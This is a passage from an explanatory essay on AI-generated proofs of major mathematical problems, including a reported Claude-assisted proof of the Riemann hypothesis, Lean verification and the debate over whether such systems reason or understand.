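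With so many attempts, a company could be solving only the famous problems that happen to suit its model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this suspicion was reasonable about earlier results, but that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. Success on a problem that others chose is stronger evidence than a success selected afterwards from a list of thousands. The Riemann hypothesis is still only one problem, though, and Aaronson points to P versus NP, which people have long regarded as the ultimate test and which remains open.

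### How foreign the methods are

In December 2025, Tao wrote on Mastodon that current tools were acquiring "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by more or less ad hoc means, though he doubted they were close to genuine general intelligence. Those means might rely on chance or brute force, be unreliable, and come from tricks in the training data. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which is less wonderful once the audience learns how it works.

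In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model made progress on a problem close to the Riemann hypothesis, raising the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model first tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, and produced 31 million tokens in all. Mathematicians abandon most of their ideas too, but few would try 650 on one problem. Anthropic said it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

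By Tao's calculation, crude brute force doesn't explain the Jacobian map. Borrowed tricks remain a possible explanation, though "trick" understates what mathematicians have found in the Riemann proof so far. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of two large modern theories, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres reports a number theorist's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People developed all of this mathematics, but the combination is unusual because no single person has mastered so many fields.

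The number of lines in a Lean proof is a poor guide to how human the argument is. In a separate project, Claude translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which Anthropic reports took 13 million lines. Wiles's paper is 129 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE. He could rely on theorems others had published, while the Lean version had to prove in full detail whatever Mathlib lacked. A proof of ordinary length for a human mathematician can therefore be nearly as long in Lean as Alpöge's.

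The 250,000 pages of prose are harder to explain away. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument massively, as they did with the Jacobian map. If he is right, much of the length comes from clumsy exposition or needless detours. If the proof can't be made much shorter, it would be beyond any unaided person, even though each step is of a familiar kind.

Models have also made discoveries in an order that surprised experts. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the zeta function has no zeros in a wide region on either side of the line, but did not prove that all the zeros lie on the line. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

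A human proof would make comparison easier, but nobody has completed one. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours, and Masullo himself considers it far from ready.

This evidence concerns the written mathematics. A finished proof doesn't show how the network arrived at each line. Similarly, when Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its explanation didn't show how it had computed the sum.

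### Whether it is true, whether the machine reasoned, and whether people understand it

Aaronson meant his post's title about stochastic parrots as a joke. He later added a note because people on social media were scolding him for using a demeaning term for machines that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claimed that language models have no intention to communicate and make no reference to meaning. AI proofs in Lean don't refute this, because a Lean proof needs neither; the kernel checks symbols purely by their form. But the paper also described models as stitching text together haphazardly, and valid Lean proofs are evidence against that description because haphazard text doesn't pass the kernel's check.

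The result is more damaging to the last premise of the autocomplete argument, that a system without understanding cannot do the work of a person who has it. Critics who maintain that Claude understands no mathematics must now accept that a system without understanding can play a leading part in proving what the best mathematicians could not. To keep the premise for work of this kind, they would have to grant that Claude understands some mathematics.

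The models reasoned if reasoning means finding a chain of valid steps to a distant conclusion without trying all the alternatives. If it requires a conscious grasp of the steps, the proofs are no evidence either way.

Gary Marcus questions what such results show beyond mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, its training data, the model's architecture or its failure rate, so outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with Lean's help. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain".

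The 4,000 problems OpenAI posed now give a rough answer to his complaint about the failure rate, but most of his other complaints stand. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, so Lean did not verify most of them. Lean verification does improve reliability. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October and repaired 14, and Aaronson observed in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

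The results cover most of the broad areas of mathematics, so they show generality within the field. They can't show that the ability extends to work without a checker, and AI agents' failures at open-ended research suggest that much of it does not. A language model working with Lean is also the kind of hybrid Marcus favours, so he can accept the Riemann proof without giving up his view of what a neural network can do alone.

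In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) raise a different objection, which is about people rather than machines. They distinguish logical proof, which can be checked mechanically, from intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could produce an enormously complicated valid argument without grasping why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede say that a machine that supplies only a logical proof has given an answer, and that a solution requires both kinds.

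*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* applies the same standard to the later result. It argues that an intelligible proof is valuable partly because a reader can in principle check it without trusting anyone. A person who believes the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted 17 million lines has to trust the programs and whoever wrote them.

De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge the opposite problem, that an argument can convey a grand idea without proving the theorem. Mathematicians have also accepted proofs that give little insight. In 1976, Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and people call the result a theorem. "Empty triumph" is therefore too strong for a result that thousands of published papers had assumed without proof and can now rely on, regardless of who understands why it holds.

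Their objection also does not help settle the autocomplete dispute. Whether a proof gives people insight depends on its readers as well as its author, so a lack of insight among mathematicians is not evidence that the machine failed to reason. A brilliant human mathematician could also write a valid proof that others cannot follow.

Unreadable proofs have drawbacks for mathematics. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, who described a colleague finding one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's solutions. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Even a readable paper with a Lean proof may not have been verified. Torres describes a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The study found that the Lean proof did not correspond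 to the written one, so checking the Lean proof had not verified the paper's argument.

Shortly before that result appeared, Tao had warned on Mastodon that an AI solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He wrote that the problem mattered little for practical work such as weather forecasting, where numerical methods already work well, and that much of its value lay in the methods people might develop while solving it.

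In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson makes a related case for keeping human understanding central. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. But he says people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI models. Some results take mathematicians much longer to understand than others. Tao published his explanation of the Jacobian map the day after the announcement. Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of his own Riemann proof, and Aaronson expects other mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas.
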